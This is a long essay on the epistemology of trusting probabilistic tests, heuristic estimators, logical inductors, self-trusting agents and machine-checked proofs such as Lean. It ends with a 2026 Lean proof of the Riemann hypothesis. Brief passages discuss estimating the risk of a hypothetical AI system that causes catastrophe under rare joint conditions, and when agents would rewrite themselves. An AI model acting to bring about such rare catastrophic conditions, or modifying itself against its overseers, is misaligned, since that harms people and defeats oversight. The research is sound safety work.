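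Easwaran identifies a real difference between the tester and her reader. She knows how she made her choices, while he has only the output and needs a linking premise about her honesty. But this seems a weak reason for a complete ban, because a reader who doubts her can repeat the test with far less effort than it takes to check 10,000 pages.

### The presumption of independence

The probability in the Miller–Rabin test comes from the test's random choices. The number of pairs of twin primes (primes that differ by 2) below a million doesn't depend on any random choices. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) uses twin primes to show how deduction can still lead to an estimate.

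Around a large number x, about one number in ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. If x and x + 2 were prime independently of each other, both would be prime with probability 1/(ln x)². Adding up these probabilities for every x below a million gives about 6,250 pairs. But they are not independent. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Together with similar corrections for divisibility by 3, 5 and so on, this raises the estimate by about 32%, to 8,250. The true number is 8,169.

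The presumption of independence is the rule that if we have probabilities for A and B and know nothing about how A and B are related, we multiply those probabilities, and revise the result if we find a connection. The rest of the argument is ordinary deduction.

The estimate can be wrong by chance. It predicts one or two pairs of twin primes between 10,000 and 10,100, and there are four. A more serious danger is a connection between the numbers that nobody has noticed, because the calculated probability accounts only for chance. For example, the same reasoning gives a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many pairs of primes x and x + 1. In fact, 2 and 3 are the only such pair, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even.

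Oversights can be much harder to spot. A similar argument predicts that a³ + b³ = c³ has infinitely many solutions in positive whole numbers, about three with a and b up to a million. The equation has none, because any large solution would have to come from a smaller one by a certain formula, and there is no small solution to start from.

Christiano and colleagues would like a program that can do this kind of reasoning about any quantity. This program, called a heuristic estimator, would take a mathematical expression and a set of arguments about it, and return a best estimate based on them. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of adding up the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 to 120. Without any arguments, the estimator should treat each digit as 4.5 on average, for a total of 90. A proof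 that the first digit is 5 should raise the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 should bring it back to 90. After twenty such proofs, the estimate is 78, the exact sum.

### Two ways to learn from a computed value

Suppose a sum has a million terms. We have no reason to expect any of them to be positive or negative, so we estimate each as 0. We then compute a thousand terms, and every one is 7.

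The deductive response is to raise the estimate of the total from 0 to 7,000, because the computed terms are part of the total and we still estimate each of the other 999,000 terms as 0. The inductive response is to infer that the other terms are probably 7 too, which raises the estimate to about 7 million.

How we chose the terms affects the inductive update but not the deductive one. In the deductive update, each term changes our estimate of the total by the difference between its value and our earlier estimate of it, even if we went looking for sevens. In the inductive update, a thousand terms picked at random are very likely to resemble the rest, but a thousand picked because they were sevens are almost no evidence about the others. The size of the inductive update also depends on how many terms we have already seen and what we expected beforehand.

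An estimate can be deductive even if it uses randomly chosen points. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) considers a function that is +1 for numbers with an even number of prime factors and −1 for the others. To estimate its average over all numbers up to 2³⁰, an inductive and a deductive estimator can both compute it at m random points and add up the results. The inductive estimator then divides the sum by m, while the deductive one divides it by 2³⁰ because it still estimates the function as 0 everywhere else.

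Christiano and colleagues accept that a large random sample is more convincing than a heuristic argument, because it can't overlook a key consideration, and they expect good reasoning to use both. They study the deductive part separately because an argument can explain why a pattern holds, whereas a sample shows only that there must be some reason for it.

Arguments can also deal with events too rare to sample. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI system that causes a catastrophe only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Measuring the risk by sampling the system's behaviour would take about 10¹⁸ trials. Someone who knew how the conditions combined could estimate each probability separately, with about 3 million trials in all, and multiply the results.

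### Six conditions that nobody can meet together

In 2022 Christiano and colleagues listed six conditions for a good estimator:

- The estimate of a known constant is that constant.
- The estimate of a sum is the sum of the estimates, and doubling a quantity doubles its estimate.
- If the estimator has a proof that a quantity is at least 0, its estimate is at least 0, whatever other arguments it has.
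- Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments makes no difference.
- If no argument connects X with Y, the estimate of X × Y is the estimate of X times the estimate of Y.

They knew of no estimator that met all six. One simple estimator takes the midpoint between the lowest and highest values that a quantity has not been proved unable to have. Suppose A and B are each either 0 or 1. Exactly one of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) is 1, so their sum is 1. But if we can prove only that each of the four is 0 or 1, we estimate each as ½, and the estimates add up to 2.

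Christiano and colleagues' best attempt is to track some of the connections between quantities and presume that there are no others. Suppose five quantities each have a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 1, and each neighbouring pair has a covariance (a measure of how far they vary together) of 0.9. If we add the first, third and fifth quantities and subtract the second and fourth, this method estimates the variance of the result as 5 − 8 × 0.9, or −2.2. An average of squares can't be negative, so the presumption of independence has given an estimate that is provably wrong. Replacing −2.2 with 0 would discard information and make the estimates inconsistent with one another. In this case it is better to presume that quantities two places apart have a covariance of 0.9², those three places apart 0.9³, and so on, which gives a variance of about 1. They didn't know how to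 extend this correction efficiently to the general case.

### Valid arguments that make an estimate worse

They deliberately left out a seventh condition, that more arguments should always improve the estimate. Suppose A, B and C are each 1 or −1, and we estimate their sum as 0. If we prove that A is 1, we should change the estimate to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the sum is −1, so the estimate's error has grown from 1 to 2 even though we reasoned correctly.

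This can happen by chance, but someone who wants to mislead us can also cause it by computing only the terms that support the wrong conclusion. Hearing from both sides doesn't always help. If a third of the terms are 2 and the rest are −1, the terms average zero, but the side that computes the 2s shifts the total twice as much per term as the side that computes the −1s. A proof, by contrast, never misleads us, no matter who found it.

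Anyone who gets heuristic arguments from other people needs to know how those people chose the arguments, just as the reader of a Miller–Rabin test needs to know how the bases were chosen. An estimator whose only inputs are the arguments can't take this into account. Unlike a complete proof, deductive support that falls short of proof therefore depends on facts about the person who supplies it.

### Trusting an argument that one has not seen

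Suppose an argument shows only that there is another argument for X being large. Christiano and colleagues say that an estimator that trusts itself should raise its estimate of X without seeing the other argument. By Löb's theorem, an ordinary proof system can't prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" unless it can already prove the statement.

They think an estimator might avoid this obstacle. It would treat the existence of the other argument as a reason to think that X is large, but one it could later overrule. It wouldn't have to give a high probability to the conditional "if there is an argument that X is large, then X is large", and it probably shouldn't, since someone who selects arguments can often find some for a high estimate and others for a low one.

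An estimator like this might conclude that ZFC is almost certainly consistent. ZFC proves that for every finite set of its axioms, there is a proof that those axioms are consistent. If the existence of a proof is a good enough reason to accept what it proves, the estimator can infer that every finite set is almost certainly consistent, and so that ZFC is too. It would withdraw this conclusion if somebody found a contradiction in ZFC.

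Christiano and colleagues stress that this is speculation about a program nobody can yet write. Like someone listening to a witness, a Bayesian who trusted herself in this way could end up no surer of X than she already was of the conditional. This limit may not apply to an estimator, because its arguments are calculations rather than events it observes, but there is no way to tell without a worked-out estimator.

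### Unpredictable errors and coincidences

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues proposed a further condition in 2024, that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. In their example, before the estimator sees the proof about the first digit, its best guess of what it will estimate afterwards should be 90. If that guess were 92, it should already have raised its estimate to 92. Let G(Y | Π) be the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π, and let Π′ be some of those arguments. Then:

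G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

This is modelled on the law of iterated expectations in probability theory. But an estimator could satisfy it by treating questions about its own estimates as a special case, which would show nothing about its other estimates. The paper therefore also considers a more objective test, which an estimator passes if its errors average to zero over a known range of problems and are unrelated to certain simple predictors. For one natural problem, the paper proves that computing a linear estimator that passes is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to an arbitrary logic puzzle. Approximate versions are feasible under some assumptions.

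Another part of the programme concerns whether there is always an argument to find. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has suggested that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason. If 11% of the digits of pi were 3s, for example, we would expect an explanation, though perhaps not a proof. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a conjecture about reversible circuits, which map strings of 3n bits to strings of 3n bits, never sending two to the same string. The coincidence is that no string ending in n zeros maps to a string ending in n zeros. For a random map of this kind, the probability is about e^(−2ⁿ), which for n = 10 is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. A circuit that flips every bit has the property for an obvious reason.

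ARC conjectures that there is a fast program to check such reasons. For every circuit with the property, some reasonably short piece of advice would make the program accept it, while for 99% of random circuits no advice would. Acceptance would be evidence that a circuit has the property, but not proof, since the program could also accept some circuits that lack the property. If the 99% were 100%, the conjecture would imply that whenever a puzzle of a very general kind has no solution, a short proof shows this, which is a much stronger claim. A March 2025 follow-up, *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture*, shows that with a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weakened version of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger ones. ARC suspects that if the conjecture is true, ZFC can neither prove nor refute it, because it seems impossible to rule out that some circuit has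 the property by chance.

Since 2025 ARC has concentrated on the more practical goal of producing deductive estimates that are at least as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computation. *A Mike's-Eye View* reports a method that does better than sampling, on average across random weights, at estimating the average output of simple neural networks. Trained networks are harder because training gives them structure, and an estimator needs arguments that describe that structure. According to the post, ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and continued failure to find good simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

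## Whether a reasoner can learn to trust its later conclusions

ARC wants a heuristic estimator whose current estimate equals the estimate it expects to make after considering more arguments. In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a similar principle for people, which he called Reflection. Under Reflection, our present probability for a claim should match the probability we expect to give it later. A clerk who wonders today how far to rely on the total he will reach tomorrow is treating his own future conclusion as an output, and Reflection would give him a linking premise.

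### Deferring to one's later self

In symbols, van Fraassen's principle is:

P_now(A | P_later(A) = x) = x

The clerk should be 90% sure of A, given that he will be 90% sure of it tomorrow. It follows that his probability for A now should equal the average of the probabilities he might have tomorrow, weighted by how likely he thinks each one is. If he thinks he is equally likely to end up 90% sure or 30% sure, he should be 60% sure now.

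It is reasonable for a reasoner to adopt now the confidence he expects to have later if he will learn only truths, forget nothing and update by Bayes' rule. The standard exceptions to this principle break one of these conditions. Suppose he knows that a pill he has swallowed will make him certain by tonight that he can fly. He shouldn't be certain of it now, because the later belief won't come from evidence. Or suppose he is sure that he had soup for lunch today. In a year he will have forgotten, and will give it a probability of 10% because he has soup about one day in ten. He shouldn't lower his confidence to 10% now, because his later self will know less about that lunch than he does. So before he applies the principle, he needs some reason to think his later self will be in at least as good a position to judge as he is.

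Dorst's *Evidence* shows that a principle of this form can fail even when we defer to someone who has all our evidence and judges it perfectly. For example, you and Imani have the same evidence, and one of you is the expert, whose opinions are exactly those the evidence supports. Imani is certain that she is the expert, and you are 50% sure that she is. You then learn that the expert is 50% sure that Imani is the expert. Since Imani is certain, the expert must be you, so your confidence that it is Imani should drop to zero, whereas under Reflection it would stay at 50%.

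The exact figure told you something that the expert didn't know when forming the opinion. Dorst's remedy is to defer only to thresholds. If P(A) is the confidence in A that your evidence supports, whatever that is, then:

P(A | P(A) ≥ t) ≥ t

If you learn that the expert is at least 70% sure that Imani is the expert, then Imani must be the expert, so you should be 100% sure, which is more than the 70% required. Dorst's full principle, Trust, applies the same requirement after any new piece of information. Unlike Reflection, Trust lets you be unsure what your evidence supports, but it still connects that doubt to your other opinions. For example, if you are 90% sure that your evidence supports at least 90% confidence in A, you should be at least 81% confident in A. Dorst also proves that you should always prefer to use free evidence exactly when Trust holds. Trust also implies that whenever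 you should be certain of something, you should be certain that you should be, which some will dislike.

Trust is a standard for ideal opinions. It does not explain how a reasoner with limited time could come to meet such a standard, particularly for its own later conclusions.

### An agent that is 99% sure of itself

Paul Christiano, who later worked on heuristic estimators, raised an early version of this question in the online post *Trusting Yourself (Formally)*. He describes a machine that makes its decisions with a deduction engine and could save energy by replacing the engine with a program that answers at random. The machine needs a reason to keep the engine, but by Löb's theorem it can't in general prove that what the engine proves is true.

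A commenter replied that the machine only has to deduce that random answers would lead to bad results. The response was that the machine would be judging the engine's value for choices it has not yet worked out. To do so, it would have to accept that if the engine recommends a box, that box is better, and Löb's theorem rules out this kind of conditional.

Christiano considered whether the machine could instead believe that it is calibrated. For every claim A and probability p, this would mean:

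P(I will give A probability p, and A is true) = p × P(I will give A probability p)

When p is 1, this again leads to Löb's theorem. He therefore considered a machine that is only 99% confident in its own calibration, meaning that the multiplier may lie between p − 0.01 and p + 0.01. He asked whether the machine could believe this without contradiction, and whether the belief would be strong enough to make it keep its engine.

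A self-referential sentence shows that this version fails too. Let L be true exactly when the machine gives L a probability below 50% at noon tomorrow. Suppose the machine understands this and states its probabilities in whole percentages. If it gives L 50% or more, L is certainly false, and if it gives L less than 50%, L is certainly true. Either way, the probability it gives is more than one point from the right one, which is 0% in the first case and 100% in the second. To satisfy the condition, the machine would have to be certain that it won't give L a probability, not even 0%. Even a tolerance of 49 points leads to the same contradiction.

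*Reflective Bayesianism* points out that someone can believe they are miscalibrated without knowing in which direction. So even a sensible machine may know of a miscalibration that it hasn't corrected.

### A market in mathematical claims

Garrabrant and colleagues avoided this problem in 2016 with a reasoner they call a logical inductor. It treats its probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents represents a probability of 30%. The reasoner sets new prices every day and has to buy and sell shares at those prices.

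A separate program, the deductive process, slowly lists theorems. On day n, for example, it might list everything that Peano arithmetic (PA) can prove in at most n characters. The reasoner accepts the listed theorems and tries to predict which will be added later.

The other participants are traders. A trader is a program that produces a rule each day for how much to buy or sell at any given prices. It must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The rule must be continuous, so that a tiny change in price never causes a sudden jump in the amount traded.

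We measure a trader's performance by valuing its shares in every way that the theorems listed so far allow. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents, a trader buys one share a day, and the theorem is listed on day 10. The trader never risks more than $4.50, the price of its first nine shares. From day 10 every share is worth $1, so after 1,000 days the trader is $500 ahead, and its profit keeps growing.

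A trader can also profit from claims that nobody settles. Suppose it buys ten shares in A at 20 cents each and ten in B at 30 cents each, and the deductive process then lists "A or B". The shares cost $5 and are now worth at least $10 together, even if PA can prove neither A nor B. A trader that could repeat this forever would exploit the market without using any knowledge of the subject.

A reasoner is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits it. The trader is a program with limited running time, whereas the bookmaker in the standard betting argument for the laws of probability may know every logical truth.

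Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such a reasoner exists by constructing one. Each day it combines a growing number of traders into a single fund and limits each trader's losses with a budget. It then searches for prices at which the fund can gain almost nothing, however the claims turn out. Such prices exist by Brouwer's fixed point theorem, which applies because the trading rules are continuous. The fund can gain at most half a dollar on day 1, a quarter on day 2, an eighth on day 3 and so on, so its total gain stays below $1. Every polynomial-time trader eventually has a fixed share of the fund, so if any of them could exploit the market, the fund could too.

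The reasoner learns patterns before it can prove them. For example, a program might always return 0, 1 or 2, although PA has no general proof of this and each run takes far longer than the last. If the reasoner kept doubting that the next output would be 0, 1 or 2, a trader could repeatedly buy those claims cheaply and profit when the deductive process confirmed them. The reasoner's price on day n for the nth claim therefore approaches $1 as n grows, perhaps centuries before the nth run ends. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

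### The self-trust theorem

The reasoner can also bet on its own future prices. Let Pₙ(A) be its price for A on day n, let Eₙ be its estimate of a quantity on day n, and let m be a later day given by some easily computed rule, such as m = 2n. For any series of claims A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on that a program can write out in polynomial time, Garrabrant and colleagues prove:

Pₙ(Aₙ) ≈ Eₙ[Pₘ(Aₙ)]

The sign ≈ means the difference between the two sides shrinks to zero as n grows, so van Fraassen's requirement that present probability match expected later probability holds in the long run.

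A reasoner can expect its later probability for a claim to match its present one and still not trust its later conclusions. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes a reasoner that is 50% sure of A and certain that it will later get the answer exactly wrong. It expects to give A a probability of 0 if A is true and 1 if A is false, so its expected later probability is 50%, the same as its present one.

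The self-trust theorem excludes this. In words, if we ask the reasoner how probable A is on the supposition that it will later give A a probability above p, it answers with at least about p. In rough symbols:

Pₙ(A | Pₘ(A) > p) ≳ p

For instance, the reasoner may now be only 30% sure of A. If it supposes that it will later be more than 95% sure, it gives A a probability of at least about 95%.

The exact theorem replaces "above p" with a weight W that rises gradually. W is 0 if the later price is p or less and 1 if the later price is at least p + δ, where δ is a small positive number. In between, W rises in a straight line. Let 1(Aₙ) be 1 if Aₙ is true and 0 if it is false. Then:

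Eₙ[1(Aₙ) × W] ≳ p × Eₙ[W]

Here ≳ means that any amount by which the left side falls short of the right shrinks to zero as n grows. Both p and δ may vary from day to day.

The theorem follows from another result in two steps:

1. Eₙ[1(Aₙ) × W] ≈ Eₙ[Pₘ(Aₙ) × W]. Roughly, if the left side kept falling short, a trader could buy at the low price now and sell at the reasoner's own higher price on day m.
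2. W is above zero only when the later price is above p, so the right side of step 1 is at least p × Eₙ[W].

The threshold has to be blurred because of sentences like L. Let L now be true exactly when its price on day m is below 50 cents. If the reasoner supposes that the price will be 50 cents or more, it can infer that L is false, so it should give L a probability of 0. But with an exact threshold, the theorem would require a probability of at least 50%.

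Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the day-m prices of such sentences converge on 50 cents. Traders would buy at any noticeably lower price and sell at any noticeably higher one, and the price eventually gets so close to 50 cents that no polynomial-time trader can predict which side it will fall on. Suppose the price is 50.01 cents and δ is one cent. If p is 50 cents, W is only 0.01, so both sides of the inequality are almost zero and L causes no trouble. If p is 49 cents, W is about 1 whichever side of 50 cents the price is on. As far as any trader can tell, about half of these sentences are true, which is more than the required 49%.

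This is why Christiano's tolerance failed. He allowed some error in how often the machine is right, but still let it suppose that it would give L one exact probability, which settles whether L is true. Imani's case went wrong in the same way, because it also depended on an exact figure. Dorst's thresholds are enough for Imani's case, but a sharp threshold still reveals whether L is true, so a reasoner that can refer to its own probabilities needs a blurred threshold.

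### Which part is proved and which is learned

Garrabrant and colleagues proved by deduction that every logical inductor comes to trust itself, so they didn't need to observe one to know this.

The reasoner's trust is inductive, because it comes from cases and not from this proof. If the reasoner repeatedly undervalued its own later judgement, some trader would repeatedly profit, and the reasoner sets its prices so that no trader can keep profiting this way. The method also avoids Löb's theorem, because the reasoner never has to be certain that whatever it concludes is true.

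A logical inductor learns to trust PA in a similar way. For any length we can specify by a computable rule, however large, it becomes nearly certain that PA has no proof of a contradiction within that length. A reasoner that assumed every system was consistent until somebody found a contradiction would do as well on this test. But a logical inductor also learns to distrust inconsistent systems. If a program can efficiently list a series of them, the price on day n of the claim that the nth system is inconsistent approaches $1 as n grows, even if the shortest contradiction is far too long to find by that day. The inductor never becomes certain that PA is consistent for proofs of every length, because PA can't prove its own consistency.

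The reasoner's trust is also partly axiomatic, since it never questions the deductive process. Suppose we give it the theorems of PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. This system is consistent if PA is, so the self-trust theorem still applies. The reasoner comes to trust its later conclusions just as firmly, including the conclusion that PA is inconsistent. Its trust in itself is therefore no evidence that its axioms are true.

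### No guarantee for any particular day

The theorem describes what happens as the number of days grows without limit, so it doesn't imply anything about day 100 or day 1,000,000. If we replace a logical inductor's prices for the first trillion days with nonsense, it is still a logical inductor, because no trader can make an unlimited profit in a finite number of days. An observer therefore can't tell from the theorem whether the reasoner has begun to trust itself by a given day, or whether it should.

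For at least one related guarantee, no program could supply the missing date. Suppose a program could take any claim and any margin and return a day after which the claim's price, if the claim is a theorem, always stays within that margin of $1. We could then find out whether any claim is a theorem by searching for a proof while checking, for smaller and smaller margins, whether the price is ever too low after the stated day. If the claim is a theorem, we eventually find a proof. If it is not, its price never settles at $1, so we eventually see a price that is too low. But no program can decide in general which claims are theorems of a system like PA.

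The theorem is also weak when the reasoner considers a high later price very improbable. Both sides of the inequality are then close to zero, so it can hold whatever the reasoner would believe given a high later price.

Even if the dates were favourable, nobody could run the algorithm for long. It tries lists of prices one after another and checks each against every combination of truth values for the claims the fund might trade. Just 100 claims have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. The algorithm also can't concentrate on a question that somebody needs answered. Garrabrant and colleagues say they don't intend it for practical use, and compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, an ideal that no computer can carry out but that practical methods can approximate.

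### Trusting later choices

A reasoner may trust its later beliefs but not the choices it will make based on them. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks the reasoner for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the reasoner $100, but only if the reasoner would have paid after heads. Before the toss, being disposed to pay is worth $45 on average. After heads, paying just loses $10, so a reasoner that decides by its updated beliefs refuses. Before the toss, such a reasoner would like to bind its later self to pay, even though it fully trusts that self's belief that the coin landed heads.

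Demski and colleagues study when an agent does not want to change itself in this way. They say that an agent at one moment trusts an agent at another if, given the opportunity, the first would not prefer to modify the second. A design tiles if agents that have it trust their later selves, so that the design repeats over time like tiles across a floor. Löb's theorem makes it hard for proof-based agents to tile. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the theorem doesn't carry over to probabilistic reasoning, but he didn't show that probabilistic agents tile.

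Demski and colleagues use updateless decision theory, which the computer scientist Wei Dai introduced in 2009. An updateless agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit itself to before it learned anything, so it pays the $10. It seems to have no reason to bind itself, because it always does what is best by its own starting probabilities, and so no other design should look better to it. *Reflective Bayesianism* finds gaps in this argument. An agent that isn't logically omniscient may not know what it will later choose, and might prefer to commit itself to a decent action rather than remain uncertain. It might also prefer to become an agent that thinks for longer.

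In the simplest theorem by Demski and colleagues, the agent chooses its whole policy at once, deciding in advance what to do in every situation. They assume that the world is fair, meaning that results depend only on how the agent outwardly behaves. Any policy that involves self-modification then has an equally good counterpart that produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues are dissatisfied with this result because the later self has no decisions left to make. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had argued that a useful theory must let an agent trust a successor whose actions it can't predict.

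Their second theorem covers an agent that makes each choice separately and so can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times and otherwise nothing. If it thinks its other press has less than a one-in-three chance of being green, it will press red, and it may end up with $5. This agent would have good reason to modify itself.

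To exclude such cases, Demski and colleagues assume that whenever a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, the agent judges each action in that policy to be at least as good as the one it would take. The theorem then follows in a few lines. But they admit that this assumption builds in the self-trust the theorem was supposed to explain.

### Replacing the assumption

Their third theorem therefore replaces this assumption with several narrower ones. A self-modification can change only one later response, and can't force a further modification. Rewiring is also worth exactly as much as pretending to rewire and then acting in the same way. Suppose a robot could use a soldering iron today to make itself turn left tomorrow. The argument that it has no reason to do so is as follows:

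1. Rewiring itself is worth the same as pretending to solder today and turning left tomorrow anyway.
2. That is worth no more than the best pair of actions for today and tomorrow.
3. The best pair is worth no more than acting well today and leaving tomorrow's action to be whichever belongs to the best pair, even if the robot doesn't yet know which that is.
4. The robot knows that tomorrow it will take whichever action it then judges best, and it is certain that this will be the action from the best pair. So it loses nothing by acting well today and leaving tomorrow's self alone.

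The robot now has to reason about how it makes decisions but doesn't need to predict its action, which is an improvement on the second theorem. The weak point is step 3. It assumes that the robot values "whatever turns out best" at least as highly as the best specific action, an assumption called Faith in Joint Argmax ("argmax" means the option with the highest value). Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. Step 4 also assumes that today's and tomorrow's choices fit together. So the robot still has to partly assume that its own judgement is good, though the assumption is now more precise.

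They hope that logical induction can supply what is missing, but it doesn't yet fit with updateless decision theory. An updateless agent acts on its starting probabilities, and a logical inductor's early probabilities can be almost anything. Demski and Martín Soto had already combined the two theories in 2023, but they didn't prove a theorem about trust.

A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to replace the faith with learning. It first allows the agent's estimate of "whatever turns out best" to be too low by some amount ε. This error does not grow in the course of the argument, so the agent prefers self-modification by at most ε. The agent then improves its estimates by comparing them with the rewards it receives, and under further assumptions the average error over time shrinks to zero.

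An agent's average error can shrink to zero while it continues to make serious errors. Suppose the agent badly misjudges itself on days 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. After a million days it has done so only seven times, so its average error is tiny. But on each of those days it may want to rewrite itself, and if rewrites are permanent, it can't undo a bad one.

The follow-up also has to assume that what the agent expects to do in one situation doesn't depend on what it does in another. It offers two ways to drop this assumption. The agent can check that the action it actually takes is the best one whatever it does in other situations, but it may then end up with a policy that isn't the best available. Or it can commit to trying every combination of ordinary actions again and again, at an ever lower rate, which lets it find the best policy. It can do this without modifying itself, because it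 can learn the value of a rewrite by acting as the rewritten agent would. An agent that makes only one decision can't use this second method.

Both papers limit the agent to changing a single later response. An agent that builds a successor with a separate set of learned probabilities would have to compare the two sets, and the follow-up leaves that case open.

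## What trust in a machine-made proof rests on

Nobody can run a logical inductor for long, but mathematicians have had to decide how far to trust real machines since 1976, when a computer supplied part of the proof of the four-colour theorem. Philosophers then argued about whether anyone had proved the theorem or had only tested it thoroughly.

### The four-colour theorem

The four colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries sharing a border have different colours. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879. Every map has a country with at most five neighbours. Kempe removed such a country, coloured the rest of the map and put the country back. If its neighbours didn't use all four colours, he gave it an unused one. If they did, he tried to free one by swapping two colours along a chain of adjoining countries. A country with five neighbours sometimes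 needed two swaps, and Kempe assumed that they would not interfere with each other. In 1890 Percy Heawood published a map on which they do.

Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem was short enough to read in a sitting, yet mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before one of them found the error. Hume thought a mathematician could be fully confident of a proof once the learned world had approved it, but in this case the learned world was wrong. The theorem is true, so Kempe reached a correct conclusion by faulty reasoning.

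Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem in 1976. They listed well over a thousand arrangements of countries and showed that any smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one. A computer then took more than 1,000 hours to confirm that such a map can't contain any of them, a check nobody could repeat by hand.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem made mathematics partly empirical. He held that a mathematician must be able to survey a proof, or go through it and see that it works, and nobody had surveyed this one. For one crucial step, readers had only a report of what a computer had done, much like the report of an experiment.

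Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who have a genius called Simon. At first Simon publishes proofs that the others can check. Later he only assures them that he has verified his results, and they come to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer has the same form. We have better evidence that computers are reliable than the Martians have that Simon is, but our evidence comes from experience.

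Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied in 1980 that this was nothing new, because anyone who relies on a long hand calculation also assumes that the person who did it made no mistake. This seems right, and it extends Tymoczko's conclusion to much of older mathematics.

Tyler Burge argued in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998) that, unless we have grounds for doubt, we are entitled to believe a theorem proved by a computer without experimental evidence that the computer is reliable. His reason was that an intelligible printout is a sign of a rational source, even if the reasoning ultimately comes from the people who built the machine. He accepted that we need our eyes to read the printout, but held that they only give us access to what it says, as they do when we read a proof on paper, and are not part of our justification for believing it.

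Burge's argument also implies that the Martians are entitled to believe Simon, and that someone who knew nothing about chatbots would be entitled to believe one. The argument concerns whether we may believe a machine at all, so someone who has to choose between two machines, or decide how much to risk on a result, needs to know more about how the machines work or how they have performed.

### A checker small enough to trust

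Human referees also struggle to check long proofs. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no way of stacking equal spheres is denser than a grocer's pile of oranges. Twelve referees worked on it for four years and said they were 99% sure it was correct, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta*. Hales then had a machine check every step, which took until 2014.

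In 1979, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis wrote that for almost all theorems, nobody would ever carry out a formal deduction. Bernstein (2025), in *Papers with computer-checked proofs*, quotes them and offers case studies to show that doing so is now often practical for authors.

The most popular software for checking proofs is Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe its design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proof terms, which are complete proofs written as formal expressions. This design follows the pattern of Milner's LCF.

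One theorem on de Moura's slides is that the square of an odd number is odd, where a number n is odd if n = 2k + 1 for some k. The proof term must contain a number that plays the role of k for the square, here 2k² + 2k, and a derivation of (2k + 1)² = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1. A person or a language model can find 2k² + 2k by any method, including guessing. A large program called the elaborator fills in the steps they left out, and the kernel then checks the finished term against fixed rules. If the elaborator makes a mistake, the kernel should reject the result, so users don't have to trust the elaborator.

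In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1998), the computer scientist Robert Pollack asked how one person's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem could give somebody else a reason to believe the theorem. He distinguished whether the file is a correct derivation from whether the derived formula means what Fermat meant. A machine can settle whether the derivation is correct. Pollack advised doubters to use a checker simple enough to understand or even write themselves. They could then believe the checker's program much as they believe an ordinary proof in a journal. To find out what the formula means, they have to read it and the definitions it uses.

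Pollack hoped to reduce belief in a machine-checked proof to belief in an ordinary one, but he admitted that he had not entirely succeeded. He agreed with Tymoczko that someone who relies on a checker also relies on empirical knowledge about the machine that runs it.

### The Riemann hypothesis, link by link

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros are closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the next day that the statement and the proof were correct.

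No human has read the whole proof. People who accept it infer that the hypothesis is true because checkers accepted a file. This inference works only if four separate claims are true.

**The formal statement matches what Riemann meant.** Alpöge didn't write the statement, which was already in Mathlib as part of a project described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). In words, if the zeta function is 0 at s, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is ½. The exception for 1 shows why the details need care. In ordinary mathematics the zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires one, so Mathlib assigns a meaningless value and the statement excludes it. Subtraction can mislead readers in a similar way, because Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on).

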